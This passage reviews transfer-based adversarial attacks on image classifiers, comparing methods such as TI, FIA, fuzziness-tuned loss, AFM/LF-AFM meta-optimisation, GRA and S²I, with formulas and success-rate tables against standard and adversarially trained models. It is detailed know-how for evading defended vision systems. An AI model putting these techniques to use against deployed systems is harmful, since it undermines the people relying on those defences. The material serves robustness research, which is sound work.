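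The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues tested the same TI images on both kinds of target. With a standard ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ε = 16, switching from MI-FGSM to TI lowered average success against seven other standard models from 34.3% to 31.1%, but raised it against five defences from 31.5% to 37.7%. The losses were concentrated in particular architectures. Success against Swin, a vision transformer that processes an image in patches, fell from 28.1% to 19.0%, while success against VGG-16 did not change. Most of the gains came from defences that clean the input, and success against the one adversarially trained target rose only from 40.6% to 41.7%.

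Two studies of other attacks varied the amount of smoothing directly. *Improving the Robustness of Adversarial Attacks Using an Affine-Invariant Gradient Estimator* (2021) extends the idea from shifts to transformations such as rotation and scaling. It tested kernels from 1 to 31 pixels wide. Beyond 15 pixels, success levelled off or fell on most targets but kept rising on a model trained with ensemble adversarial training, so the best kernel width depends on the target.

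*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) trains a generator, a network that produces the perturbation in a single pass, and smooths its output. Smoothing slightly reduced success against standard models and clearly increased it against adversarially trained ones. Larger kernels reduced success against both the standard and the adversarially trained IncRes-v2, and a kernel width of only 3 worked best against the adversarially trained version. In both studies, smoothing favoured adversarially trained targets, but the best width for one attack is a poor guide to the best width for another.

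### Attacking important features

In *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) change the loss more radically. They argue that an ordinary attack damages whatever features the surrogate uses, including noisy ones that other models lack. Their feature importance-aware attack (FIA) is designed to damage only features that belong to the object, because different models are likely to share those.

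The attack first measures importance. Let fₖ(x) be the features at layer k of the surrogate, and l(x, y) its logit for the correct label, meaning the raw score before the network converts scores into probabilities. The gradient of l with respect to fₖ gives the contribution of each feature to the correct answer. A single such gradient is noisy, so FIA randomly sets some of the image's pixels to zero, computes the gradient, and repeats this for N masks:

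Δ = (1/C) · Σₙ ∂l(x ⊙ Mₙ, y) / ∂fₖ(x ⊙ Mₙ)

Each mask Mₙ removes each pixel with probability p, ⊙ denotes entrywise multiplication, and C scales the result to length 1. Random masking disturbs fine detail but preserves the object's overall structure. Gradient contributions that depend on fine detail vary between masks and tend to cancel, while those that depend on the overall structure are more stable and add up. With N = 30, this stage computes 30 gradients, and it runs only once, on the clean image.

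The attack then keeps Δ fixed and minimises

L(x_adv) = Σ ( Δ ⊙ fₖ(x_adv) )

with the momentum method, stepping against the gradient instead of along it. Suppose two features have weights 0.8 and −0.6 and values 3 and 1 on the clean image, so that L = 1.8. If the attack lowers the first feature to 1 and raises the second to 2, L falls to −0.4. It suppresses a feature that supports the correct label and strengthens one that speaks against it. Layer k should be in the middle of the network, since early layers hold only basic patterns and late ones are specific to the surrogate.

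The table gives average success rates in per cent, calculated from Wang and colleagues' results at ε = 16. The averages for standard models cover six models, excluding the surrogate. Those for adversarially trained models cover five, including the three from ensemble adversarial training.

| Surrogate | Standard: MI-FGSM | Standard: FIA | Adv. trained: MI-FGSM | Adv. trained: TI | Adv. trained: FIA |
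|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inc-v3 | 36.7 | 74.0 | 15.9 | 28.7 | 43.8 |
| IncRes-v2 | 46.6 | 73.7 | 22.4 | 40.6 | 48.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 64.6 | 87.3 | 33.5 | 40.8 | 60.0 |
| VGG-16 | 84.4 | 96.0 | 59.8 | 50.2 | 83.3 |

FIA raised success against both standard and adversarially trained models from every surrogate, and on average it beat TI against the adversarially trained models without any smoothing. But the gap between the two groups widened from 21 to 30 points when Inc-v3 was the surrogate. Against IncRes-v2ens, the most resistant target, FIA from Inc-v3 reached 23.5%, while TI combined with DIM reached 30.4%.

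TI's advantage depends on the surrogate as well as the target. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, TI lowered success against the adversarially trained models by almost ten points, and success fell on all five. FIA combined with TI, DIM and a further method that spreads the perturbation over patches also did worse than FIA alone from that surrogate. One possible reason is that VGG-16's unfiltered gradient already transfers well, so TI's smoothing kernel removes useful directions along with useless ones.

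An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what they contribute, supports the explanation that feature weights matter. Wang and colleagues compared their loss, which uses averaged weights, with one that distorts all features equally and one that takes its weights from a single unmasked gradient. The averaged weights did best in every case. The evidence that they identify "object-aware" features is weaker, since it consists mainly of example heat maps.

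FIA's best setting also depends somewhat on the target. Wang and colleagues removed pixels with probability 0.3 when attacking standard models and 0.1 when attacking defended ones, because they found that these values worked best against each group. The table therefore combines results from two versions of the attack, as the TI table did. Using one probability for both groups would probably lose little compared with FIA's overall gain, because changing the probability had broadly similar effects across targets.

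### Rescaling the loss

The last of the three changes, from *Fuzziness-tuned* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023), leaves the image, the features and the gradient filter alone. The paper starts from the observation that at ε = 8, half the usual budget, even strong attacks fool the surrogate far more often than they fool other models. Examples that fool the surrogate but not the target lie in what the paper calls the "fuzzy domain". An example can end up there because the attack has lowered the surrogate's logit for the correct label too little, or so much that the perturbation fits only the surrogate.

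Their remedy adds two parameters to cross-entropy. Confidence scaling multiplies the correct label's logit z_o by K, and temperature scaling divides all logits by τ:

L = −log( e^(K·z_o/τ) / ( e^(K·z_o/τ) + Σ_{c≠o} e^(z_c/τ) ) )

With K = τ = 1, L is ordinary cross-entropy. The two parameters set the weights in the gradient of L, which is a weighted mix of the gradients of all the logits. One part of the mix lowers the correct logit and the others raise the wrong ones. Confidence scaling gives the correct logit a share of K/(K + 1). Temperature doesn't change that balance, but it spreads the remaining weight more evenly over the wrong labels. The next table shows the weights for an example that Yang and colleagues use, with five labels whose logits are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, where the first label is correct.

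| Setting | Correct label | Wrong label 1 | Wrong label 2 | Wrong label 3 | Wrong label 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1, τ = 1 | 50% | 32% | 12% | 4% | 2% |
| K = 2, τ = 1 | 67% | 21% | 8% | 3% | 1% |
| K = 1, τ = 8 | 50% | 15% | 13% | 12% | 10% |

Under ordinary cross-entropy, each step depends heavily on which wrong label currently has the highest logit, and that label can change during the attack. A high temperature reduces this dependence, so successive steps should point in more similar directions. Yang and colleagues prove this under the assumption that the gradients of the different logits are orthogonal, which may not hold for real networks.

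In ten of the eleven combinations of attack and surrogate that Yang and colleagues tested on both standard and defended models, the average gain was larger on the standard models. Their headline figures for ImageNet, gains of up to 4.14 percentage points on five standard models and up to 6.11 on eight defences, suggest the opposite, but they come from different attacks. The first is for an attack that combines scaled copies of the image with a form of momentum. The second is for FIA with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, using the new loss to compute the feature weights, and the gain on standard models in that same run was 9.5 points.

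The new loss helps mainly against defences in which a standard model still classifies the input. Six of the eight defences clean or alter the input of MobileNet-v2, which is otherwise a standard model. Only Inc-v3adv and IncRes-v2ens are adversarially trained. Attack success against each of these two rose by about one point on average over the eleven combinations, with individual changes between −0.8 and +3.5 points. In the FIA run with the 6.11-point gain, success against each rose by less than two points, while success against JPEG compression rose by more than nine.

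Even the gains on standard models may be somewhat overstated, because Yang and colleagues chose K and τ from charts of average success on the target models. A real attacker without access to those models could not do this.

### Comparing the three, and later attacks

All three methods predate 2025, and their original tests used different surrogates, budgets and targets. The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues tested them under the same conditions, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ε = 16. The table gives success rates in per cent for three standard targets, one adversarially trained model, and DiffPure, a defence that uses an image-generating diffusion model to clean the input.

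| Attack | VGG-16 | Inc-v3 | Swin | Adv. trained | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.9 | 37.4 | 28.1 | 40.6 | 13.3 |
| TI | 57.9 | 38.9 | 19.0 | 41.7 | 32.3 |
| FIA | 71.2 | 40.2 | 33.1 | 41.1 | 12.1 |
| Fuzziness-tuned | 57.3 | 33.7 | 26.6 | 40.3 | 12.5 |
| BFA | 94.1 | 84.8 | 82.3 | 44.6 | 26.0 |
| MEF | 95.3 | 91.4 | 88.3 | 47.6 | 44.3 |
| OPS | 98.8 | 98.7 | 96.3 | 60.9 | 88.9 |

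Of the three, only TI shifts success from standard to defended targets. FIA raised success rates on both groups in its original tests, but here its advantage is smaller and mostly limited to the standard models. The fuzziness-tuned loss does not improve on MI-FGSM for any of the five targets, possibly in part because Yang and colleagues designed it for ε = 8 and the budget here is larger.

The last three rows are later attacks. BFA refines FIA's feature weights to suppress features specific to the surrogate. MEF searches for flat regions, where the loss stays high even if the image changes a little further. OPS calculates gradients under many transformations and random perturbations. All three raise success on both kinds of target, and by far more than the earlier methods, which suggests that the trade-off between the two comes from particular objectives and doesn't apply to every attack.

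Their progress is still uneven. From MI-FGSM to MEF, the success rate rose by 60 percentage points against Swin but by only 7 against the adversarially trained model. OPS raised it by 20 points against the adversarially trained model, but at a success rate of 60.9%, that model was still the hardest of the review's thirteen targets to fool.

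## Why can the two goals conflict as iterations proceed?

Weng and colleagues split the usual ten iterations of an attack between two objectives, one suited to standard models and the other to adversarially trained models. In general, the more iterations they gave to one objective, the less often the final images fooled the other kind of model.

This conflict arises from dividing a fixed number of steps between two objectives. It is easy to confuse with the effects of running more iterations or taking longer steps, partly because the usual rule α = ε/T makes every step shorter as T increases. The table lists each possible change separately, with examples for ε = 16.

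| Change to the attack | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| More iterations with shorter steps | 20 steps of 0.8 instead of 10 steps of 1.6 | The furthest a pixel can move in total |
| More iterations with the same step size | 50 steps of 1.6 | The length of each step |
| Longer steps | 10 steps of 3.2 | The number of gradients |
| Two objectives in turn | 5 steps of 1.6 with each objective | The number and length of the steps |

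### Running more iterations

Dong and colleagues, who introduced the momentum attack MI-FGSM, varied the number of iterations from 1 to 10 with Inc-v3 as the surrogate. As the number rose, I-FGSM's success against three other standard models gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. They did not repeat this test on adversarially trained targets, but their main results allow a rougher comparison because both attacks are identical to FGSM with one iteration. The table shows average success rates (%) calculated from those results.

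| Attack on Inc-v3 | Iterations | Three standard targets | Three adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 26.6 | 9.0 |
| I-FGSM | 10 | 19.6 | 6.0 |
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 44.1 | 12.7 |

Increasing the number of iterations from one to ten made attacks without momentum less successful against both standard and adversarially trained models, and attacks with momentum more successful against both. So the number of iterations did not create a trade-off between the two goals here, although momentum helped more against the standard models.

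Momentum does not always prevent the decline. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) generated adversarial images on Inc-v3 with up to 20 iterations and tested them on Inc-v4. The success rate fell with more iterations for I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and their own attack, which replaces momentum with a version of the Adam optimiser.

The best number of iterations also depends on the attack. In *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024) compared seven attacks over 1 to 20 iterations, with VGG-16 as the surrogate and other standard models as targets. I-FGSM got worse with more iterations, averaging 36.1% success at ten iterations compared with 51.6% at its best setting. At ten iterations, MI-FGSM was within about one percentage point of its best. VMI-FGSM, which corrects each gradient using gradients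 from randomly chosen nearby points, kept improving up to 20 iterations. GIMI-FGSM, which builds up momentum in several preliminary iterations, peaked at five attack iterations.

These results mostly concern attacks that take more, shorter steps. If the step size stays fixed instead, the steps add up to more movement than the budget allows. Once a pixel value reaches the edge of the budget, later iterations can change it only if the direction reverses, so they mainly revise the perturbation instead of enlarging it.

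This kind of revision often helps. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) tested several attacks with ε = 8 and a fixed step of 0.8. They typically did best at about 50 iterations and then levelled off, so a test at ten would have understated their best performance. In *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024), most attacks also became more successful with more iterations, and many levelled off at around 20 to 30. The decline that Dong and colleagues found for I-FGSM is therefore not a general rule about iterative attacks.

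### Taking longer steps

Step size affects transfer to standard and adversarially trained models differently. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021) varied the step size and the number of iterations independently instead of following the rule α = ε/T. Their main attack combined MI-FGSM with DIM and TI. They ran it on Inc-v3 for 50 iterations with ten step sizes, from 1.6 to the full budget of 16, and tested the images on three standard models and the three models from ensemble adversarial training.

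Large steps worked better against the standard models, and small steps against the adversarially trained ones. Averaged over the ten step sizes, success against the standard models was 6.9 points higher after 50 iterations than after 10.

Xie and colleagues attribute the split to differences between loss surfaces. They argue that the surrogate's loss surface is similar enough to another standard model's that even a coarse search can find a maximum they share, but that an adversarially trained model's is less similar, so only a finer search finds a suitable point. With the largest step, 16, clipping restricts a pixel value that starts at x to x − 16, x or x + 16, apart from the limits of the pixel scale. With a step of 1.6, it has 21 possible positions. The explanation is a conjecture, since the team did not measure how similar the loss surfaces are.

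They extended the runs to 200 iterations for the smallest and largest steps. Success against the adversarially trained models first rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to overfitting, meaning that the perturbation increasingly exploits peculiarities of the surrogate. A variant that randomly set some of the image's pixels to zero before each gradient calculation avoided this problem, and its success against these models was 15.5 points higher after 200 iterations than after ten. Changing how the attack computes its gradient can therefore prevent the decline.

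A smaller experiment found a similar effect from step size. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) doubled the step size of an attack that used Inc-v3 as the surrogate. Success rose slightly against standard models but fell by 5.2% to 9.3% against adversarially trained ones. They too suspect overfitting, but overfitting to Inc-v3 alone should also have reduced success against other standard models. The explanation works only if the perturbation became more specific to standard models as a group.

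A similar split appears when an attack averages gradients over a neighbourhood of the current image. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025), success against standard models peaked when the neighbourhood extended to twice the perturbation budget, while success against adversarially trained models was still rising. Beyond 3.5 times the budget, success declined against both. The paper uses twice the budget as a compromise. A wide neighbourhood is compatible with small steps, because averaging over a wide area makes each gradient less dependent on local detail, while small steps avoid relying on one gradient over a long distance.

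### Splitting the image with wavelets

The two objectives that Weng and colleagues alternated differ in which frequencies of the adversarial image they use. To separate the frequencies, the team used the discrete wavelet transform, which splits an image into a coarse version and the detail that the coarse version lacks. For one colour channel x, the transform gives four smaller images:

x_ll = L x Lᵀ, x_lh = H x Lᵀ, x_hl = L x Hᵀ, x_hh = H x Hᵀ

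L is a low-pass filter, and H is a high-pass filter, which keeps only the fast changes. Multiplying on the left filters the columns of the image, and multiplying on the right filters the rows. Only x_ll has passed through the low-pass filter in both directions. The low-frequency part of the image comes from x_ll alone, and the high-frequency part is whatever remains:

x_l = Lᵀ x_ll L

x_h = x − x_l

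The simplest wavelet, the Haar wavelet, works on blocks of two by two pixels, and x_l replaces each pixel with the average of its block. The formulas allow other wavelets, but the idea is the same. The next table shows the split for one made-up block.

| Pixel | Original | Low-frequency part | High-frequency part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 120 | 122 | −2 |
| Top right | 124 | 122 | +2 |
| Bottom left | 112 | 122 | −10 |
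| Bottom right | 132 | 122 | +10 |

Adding 16 to two of these pixels and subtracting 16 from the other two would leave the low-frequency part unchanged, while adding 16 to all four would carry over to it completely. An attack that uses only the low-frequency part therefore gains nothing from producing the first pattern.

### AFM and LF-AFM

Both objectives mix features of the clean image into features of the adversarial image inside the surrogate. Weng and colleagues adapted this from clean feature mixup, an earlier method for targeted attacks. Before the attack starts, they run x_l and x_h through the surrogate separately and store the features at every layer. At each iteration, they pick a layer k at random and replace its features with a weighted sum.

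Adversarial features mixing (AFM) uses the features of the whole adversarial image x̃:

mixed features = a · fₖ(x_l) + b · fₖ(x_h) + c · fₖ(x̃)

Low-frequency adversarial features mixing (LF-AFM) uses the features of its low-frequency part x̃_l instead:

mixed features = a · fₖ(x_l) + b · fₖ(x_h) + c · fₖ(x̃_l)

Here fₖ gives the features at layer k, and a, b and c are random weights that add up to 1. The rest of the network turns the mixed features into a prediction, and the attack follows the gradient of the resulting loss. The clean features do not depend on the perturbation, so they tend to pull the prediction back towards the correct label. A perturbation that still raises the loss across different layers and weights probably depends less on the surrogate's exact features.

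The two formulas differ only in their last term, but this difference affects the gradient as well as the input. The attack still needs a gradient for every pixel of the full image x̃. Because the wavelet split is linear, backpropagation applies the same low-pass filter to the gradient. With the Haar wavelet, all four pixels of a block receive the block's average gradient. This resembles the smoothing in the translation-invariant attack, except that LF-AFM also removes fine detail from the adversarial image before the surrogate processes it.

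Suppose the unfiltered gradients in a block are +4, +3, −1 and +2. AFM would raise three of the pixels and lower the one with −1. LF-AFM would raise all four because the average is +2. If the two objectives had the same gradient before filtering, their updates would differ only at pixels like the third, whose gradient has the opposite sign from the block average. In practice, the gradients before filtering also differ, because the surrogate receives different inputs.

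A separate comparison indicates that the choice of frequencies, not the mixing, makes an attack better suited to standard or defended models. Without mixing, attacks that used the whole adversarial image did better against standard models, and attacks that used only its low-frequency part did better against defended ones. Mixing in clean features markedly improved both attacks against both groups. The improvement was larger when Weng and colleagues mixed in the clean image's low- and high-frequency parts separately than when they mixed in features of the whole image.

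### Switching after t iterations

For the switching experiment, Weng and colleagues used MI-FGSM with AFM for the first t iterations and LF-AFM for the remaining 10 − t. They repeated the test with LF-AFM first. They ran each order with two surrogates, Inc-v3 and Res-101, which gave four sets of results. The budget, step size and decay factor had their usual values.

They averaged attack success over two groups of four models. The standard models were Inc-v3, Inc-v4, IncRes-v2 and Res-101, and the adversarially trained ones were the four usual targets. The table summarises the results with Inc-v3 as the surrogate. Using Res-101 as the surrogate gave similar results.

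| Order | Change as t increases | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM, then LF-AFM | More AFM | Success rises steadily | Success falls |
| LF-AFM, then AFM | More LF-AFM | Success falls slightly up to t = 4, then notably from t = 5 | Success rises steadily |

The two orders share their end points. For example, AFM first with t = 10 and LF-AFM first with t = 0 both use AFM throughout. In both orders, moving from ten iterations of AFM to ten of LF-AFM lowers success on standard models and raises it on adversarially trained ones, and no split did best on both groups.

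The trade-off between the two goals varies across iterations. When Weng and colleagues ran LF-AFM first for up to four iterations, the attack gained significantly against the adversarially trained models and lost only slightly against the standard ones. Using low-frequency steps for a minority of the iterations, at the start, therefore seems worthwhile, and they built their combined attack on this observation.

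The size of the trade-off is harder to judge because the team published the results as curves, without numbers for the individual splits. The average for standard models also includes the surrogate, which MI-FGSM fools almost every time with or without the switch. If success on the surrogate stays near 100%, a loss of four points on each of the other three standard models lowers the average by only three points. The "slight" loss up to t = 4 is therefore somewhat larger for models that the attacker cannot inspect.

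### A one-pixel example

Momentum offers one explanation for how early steps could have such a lasting effect. In an example with invented gradients, the normalised gradient at one pixel is always +1 under LF-AFM and always −1 under AFM. LF-AFM runs for the first five iterations and AFM for the last five, with a step of 1.6.

Without momentum, LF-AFM raises the pixel value by 8 and AFM lowers it by 8, so it ends at its original value after all ten iterations.

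With a decay factor of 1.0, the running total of gradients rises from 1 to 5 during the LF-AFM steps. Each AFM step then subtracts 1, taking the total to 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. For the first four of these steps, the pixel keeps moving up because the total is still positive, even though the current gradient points down. At the last step the total is zero, so the pixel does not move. The nine upward steps change the pixel by +14.4, close to the full budget and entirely in LF-AFM's direction.

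The next table repeats the calculation for other splits. A positive value means that LF-AFM's direction prevailed at this pixel.

| LF-AFM steps, before AFM takes over | Final change without momentum | Final change with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −16.0 | −16.0 |
| 2 | −9.6 | −4.8 |
| 3 | −6.4 | +1.6 |
| 4 | −3.2 | +8.0 |
| 5 | 0 | +14.4 |
| 6 | +3.2 | +16.0 |
| 8 | +9.6 | +16.0 |
| 10 | +16.0 | +16.0 |

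Without momentum, the result changes evenly with the split. With momentum, three early steps outweigh the seven that follow, and with six or more early steps, AFM has no effect at this pixel. If AFM ran first, it would have the same advantage.

Real gradients vary in size as well as direction. If AFM's gradient at this pixel were −3 instead of −1, the running total would turn negative at the second AFM step, and an even split would leave a change of only +3.2. An objective that starts late can therefore still reverse the updates where its gradient is strong. The objectives don't conflict where their gradients have the same sign. If both are positive, the pixel ends at +16 for every split, with or without momentum. Interference across a whole image depends on how many pixels have gradients of opposite signs and how large those gradients are.

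Weng and colleagues measured success rates, not this disagreement between gradients. The example broadly fits their results, because in it four LF-AFM steps could have a large effect before six AFM steps, and AFM could lose much of its influence at around t = 5. But success on a whole image depends on all its pixels together, so the match with t = 5 could be a coincidence. A direct test would compare the signs of the AFM and LF-AFM gradients on the same images. Comparing the directions of successive perturbations, as Dong and colleagues did for MI-FGSM, could also show what happens at the switch.

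### Other explanations for the conflict

Early steps could also matter because their gradients transfer better. Guo and colleagues ran extra rounds of attack near the clean image, then started the normal attack with the momentum from those rounds. One extra round raised success considerably, and the benefit levelled off after about five. Zhang and colleagues found that making the early steps longer and the later ones shorter can improve all seven attacks they studied, although the best schedule differed between attacks. If gradients near the clean image are more useful in general, whichever objective is optimized first gets the better gradients, even without momentum.

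Running the switching experiment with the decay factor at zero would help separate these explanations. If momentum causes the lasting effect of early steps, the order should then matter much less. In the one-pixel example, an even split leaves +9.6 at a factor of 0.9 and no change at 0.5, so a lower factor reduces the advantage of going first. But Zhang and colleagues found that factors of 1.0 or 1.2 transferred best between standard models, so an attacker who lowered the factor to make the two objectives more equal would lose much of the benefit of momentum.

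The objectives might also compete without pointing in opposite directions, if ten iterations are too few for both. Five steps of AFM would then achieve less than ten because AFM needs more steps, even if LF-AFM undoes none of its progress. More iterations would help with a shortage of steps, but would do little where the gradients have opposite signs, because one pixel value cannot move both up and down. The switching experiment always used ten iterations in total, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. The longer runs by Xie and colleagues show that attacks on both kinds of target can still improve after ten iterations, but those runs used a single objective throughout.

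## Can one attack combine the objectives without losing on either side?

In the switching experiment, each iteration followed either AFM or LF-AFM. Weng and colleagues then designed cross-frequency meta-optimisation, which uses both in every iteration, and concluded that it resolves the conflict. Their results only partly support this conclusion. The method still lowers success against standard models by about two percentage points with one surrogate, though not with another. Several attacks that were not designed to balance standard and adversarially trained models also improve success against both.

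### Cross-frequency meta-optimisation

The method borrows its structure from meta-learning, in which a learner takes trial steps on one task and then checks the result on another. Each of the ten iterations has three stages:

1. **Meta-train.** Starting from the current image x̃ₜ, the attack takes N trial steps with LF-AFM. Each step computes the LF-AFM gradient g_tr and moves the trial image by α · sign(g_tr), which produces N intermediate images.
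2. **Meta-test.** The attack computes the AFM gradient at every intermediate image and averages the N results to get g_te.
3. **Final update.** The attack discards the intermediate images, returns to x̃ₜ and takes one real step:

x̃ₜ₊₁ = Clip{ x̃ₜ + α · sign(g_tr + g_te) }

With N = 10 and α = 1.6, the trial steps can change a pixel value by up to 16, though clipping may limit the change. The AFM gradients therefore come from images that LF-AFM has already changed considerably. Weng and colleagues chose LF-AFM for the trial steps because a few early LF-AFM iterations had only slightly weakened the attack on standard models in the switching experiment.

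Each iteration needs ten LF-AFM gradients and ten AFM gradients, so a full ten-iteration attack computes 200 gradients, compared with ten for MI-FGSM. Success rose further with larger N, but the team kept N at 10 to match the amount of computation in rival attacks.

### How much of the conflict remains

Weng and colleagues tested five ways of assigning the two objectives to the first two stages. The table gives average success rates in per cent, calculated from their results for individual targets. The average for standard models covers three models, excluding the surrogate, and the average for adversarially trained models covers the usual four.

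| Trial steps | Averaged gradient | Inc-v3 surrogate: standard | Inc-v3 surrogate: adv. trained | IncRes-v2 surrogate: standard | IncRes-v2 surrogate: adv. trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFM | AFM | 90.9 | 61.0 | 90.9 | 64.8 |
| LF-AFM | LF-AFM | 85.9 | 78.7 | 88.0 | 81.8 |
| AFM | LF-AFM | 91.5 | 62.4 | 91.0 | 66.8 |
| LF-AFM | AFM (proposed method) | 89.0 | 79.6 | 91.2 | 82.8 |
| Alternating | Alternating | 90.7 | 69.7 | 91.9 | 74.3 |

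With Inc-v3 as the surrogate, the proposed method did better than LF-AFM alone against both standard and adversarially trained models. Against standard models, LF-AFM alone was 5.1 points below AFM alone, and the proposed method reduced that gap to 2.0 points. Most of the remaining gap came from Res-101, the only target outside the Inception family, where success fell from 87.1% with AFM alone to 83.7% with the proposed method.

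With IncRes-v2 as the surrogate, the method did as well as AFM alone against standard models and 18 points better against adversarially trained ones. Its success rate against Res-101 was 0.7 points lower, a difference of seven images out of 1,000 that could easily be chance. The claim that the method resolves the conflict is fair for this surrogate.

Even with Inc-v3, the trade-off is worthwhile for most attackers. Compared with alternating the objectives, the proposed method loses 1.7 points on standard models and gains 9.9 on adversarially trained ones, so its expected success is higher whenever the chance of facing an adversarially trained target is above about 15%. Above that threshold, it is also the best of the five variants, because it overtakes the others at even lower chances.

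Alternating gave no such advantage. Its success rate against adversarially trained models was close to the midpoint between the two fixed orders, which is 71.0% with Inc-v3 and 74.8% with IncRes-v2. Like switching, alternating appears to divide the benefit between the objectives.

### Why reversing the roles loses the gain

The two mixed orders gave very different results, each close to that of using only the objective from its trial steps. With Inc-v3 as the surrogate, using AFM in the trial steps and LF-AFM in the averaged gradient raised success against adversarially trained models by only 1.4 points over AFM alone.

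Unequal gradient sizes could explain this, although Weng and colleagues did not test it. The final update adds g_tr and g_te without putting them on the same scale. In the published algorithm, each trial step overwrites g_tr, so the sum includes only the last step's gradient. g_te is an average over ten images, in which gradients of opposite sign partly cancel. The larger term then determines the sign at most pixels where the two disagree.

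Suppose the last LF-AFM gradient at one pixel is +2, while six of the ten AFM gradients are −3 and the other four are +2. The AFM gradients average −1, and adding this to the LF-AFM gradient gives +1, so the pixel moves in LF-AFM's direction. With the roles reversed, a last AFM gradient of −3 and an LF-AFM average of +1.4 would sum to −1.6, and the pixel would move in AFM's direction.

The low-pass filter in LF-AFM may add to the imbalance because it usually shrinks the gradient values. In the proposed order, this would partly offset the advantage that LF-AFM's single gradient has over AFM's averaged one, leaving AFM some influence. In the reverse order, the LF-AFM gradient would be small because it is both averaged and filtered, so it would change few signs.

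The trial steps also determine where the attack computes the averaged gradient, so size may not be the whole explanation. AFM gradients from images with a strong low-frequency perturbation may be more compatible with LF-AFM. Scaling g_tr and g_te to the same L1 norm before adding them would help separate the two explanations. If size is the cause, the reversed order should then do much better against adversarially trained models.

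### A more low-frequency perturbation

The proposed method changes the low-frequency part of the image much more than five other attacks do. Weng and colleagues measured an average low-frequency distortion of 569.66 for the proposed method and 311 to 320 for the others. All six attacks had the same maximum pixel change, and their total distortion was similar, at 586 for the proposed method and 553 to 575 for the others.

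If the two distortion measures use the same scale, about 94% of the method's squared distortion is in the low-frequency part, compared with 31% to 33% for the other attacks. That part holds a quarter of all wavelet components, so the other attacks spread their perturbations fairly evenly. This suggests that the method beats them on adversarially trained models mainly by concentrating its perturbation in low frequencies, and that adding the AFM gradient does little to change this.

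The images may also be easier to recognise as altered. Sharma and colleagues found low-frequency perturbations visible at the same budget, and Weng and colleagues noticed stronger noise in smooth backgrounds. Weng and colleagues also measured the similarity between sets of images using the Fréchet inception distance. Their method scored 99.7, within the range of 94 to 110 for the others. But this measure compares the statistics of whole sets, so it is a poor substitute for asking people whether they can see the change in a single image.

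### Gains without an explicit balance

Other attacks are designed to find a more reliable gradient rather than to assign one objective to each kind of target. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2023) observed in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack* that several attacks change pixel values by only 10 to 11 on average, although the budget allows 16. Most pixels kept changing until the end, but the direction of the change often reversed. The researchers' gradient relevance attack (GRA) addresses this in two ways.

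At each iteration, GRA computes the gradient G at the current image and the average gradient Ḡ at 20 random points nearby. It then combines them as

W = s · G + (1 − s) · Ḡ

where s is the cosine similarity between G and Ḡ, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. When s = 0.2, for example, the nearby points receive 80% of the weight. GRA also shortens the step at a pixel each time its momentum changes sign, usually by multiplying it by 0.94. After nine such changes, a step of 1.6 has fallen to about 0.92.

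The nearby points can differ from the current image by up to 3.5 times the perturbation budget. In other experiments, wide neighbourhoods and short steps both favoured attacks on adversarially trained models, which may help explain GRA's results. Zhu and colleagues used Inc-v3 as the surrogate to compare GRA with Admix, an attack that mixes small portions of other images into the input. Against three standard models, GRA's average success rate was 84.0%, compared with 79.6% for Admix. Against three adversarially trained models, it was 52.0%, compared with 32.5% for Admix.

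With IncRes-v2 as the surrogate, however, GRA's average was 7.9 points higher than Admix's against the adversarially trained models but 2.8 points lower against the standard ones. Weng and colleagues repeated the comparison and found the same pattern. Whether an attack improves on both groups or trades one for the other can therefore depend on the surrogate.

GRA also performed well in the 2026 review by Wang and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Its average success rate was 71.7% against seven other standard models, 37 points higher than MI-FGSM, and 56.6% against five defences, 25 points higher. Here the gain was larger on standard models.

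The spectrum simulation attack (S²I) varies the frequencies of the input instead. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack*, measured how strongly a model's loss responds to each DCT component and found that this differs considerably between models. Their attack tries to imitate that variety with a single surrogate. It computes gradients on randomly altered copies of the image, each made by

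T(x) = IDCT( DCT(x + ξ) ⊙ M )

where ξ is Gaussian noise and M multiplies every component by a random factor. In the usual setting, the factors lie between 0.5 and 1.5, and the attack averages the gradients from 20 copies. It does not favour low or high frequencies, because every component has the same range of factors.

Long and colleagues report that their attack beats earlier ones by 6.3 to 12.2 points on standard models and by 5.6 to 23.1 points on defended ones. They found that transforming the whole image worked better than first splitting it into blocks, as is common in image compression.

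### When all attacks use input transformations

Weng and colleagues compared their method with GRA, S²I and other attacks, first alone and then with three techniques added: DIM's random resizing and padding, scaled copies of the image, and the translation-invariant attack's gradient smoothing with a 7 × 7 kernel. The table gives average success rates (%) against three other standard models and the three models from ensemble adversarial training, with Inc-v3 as the surrogate.

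| Attack | Alone: standard | Alone: adv. trained | Combined: standard | Combined: adv. trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMI-FGSM | 71.4 | 35.4 | 81.7 | 66.9 |
| Admix | 79.1 | 37.2 | 86.8 | 70.1 |
| GRA | 83.2 | 53.5 | 91.3 | 85.2 |
| S²I | 85.6 | 49.3 | 92.9 | 85.2 |
| Weng and colleagues' method | 89.0 | 77.5 | 95.0 | 89.8 |

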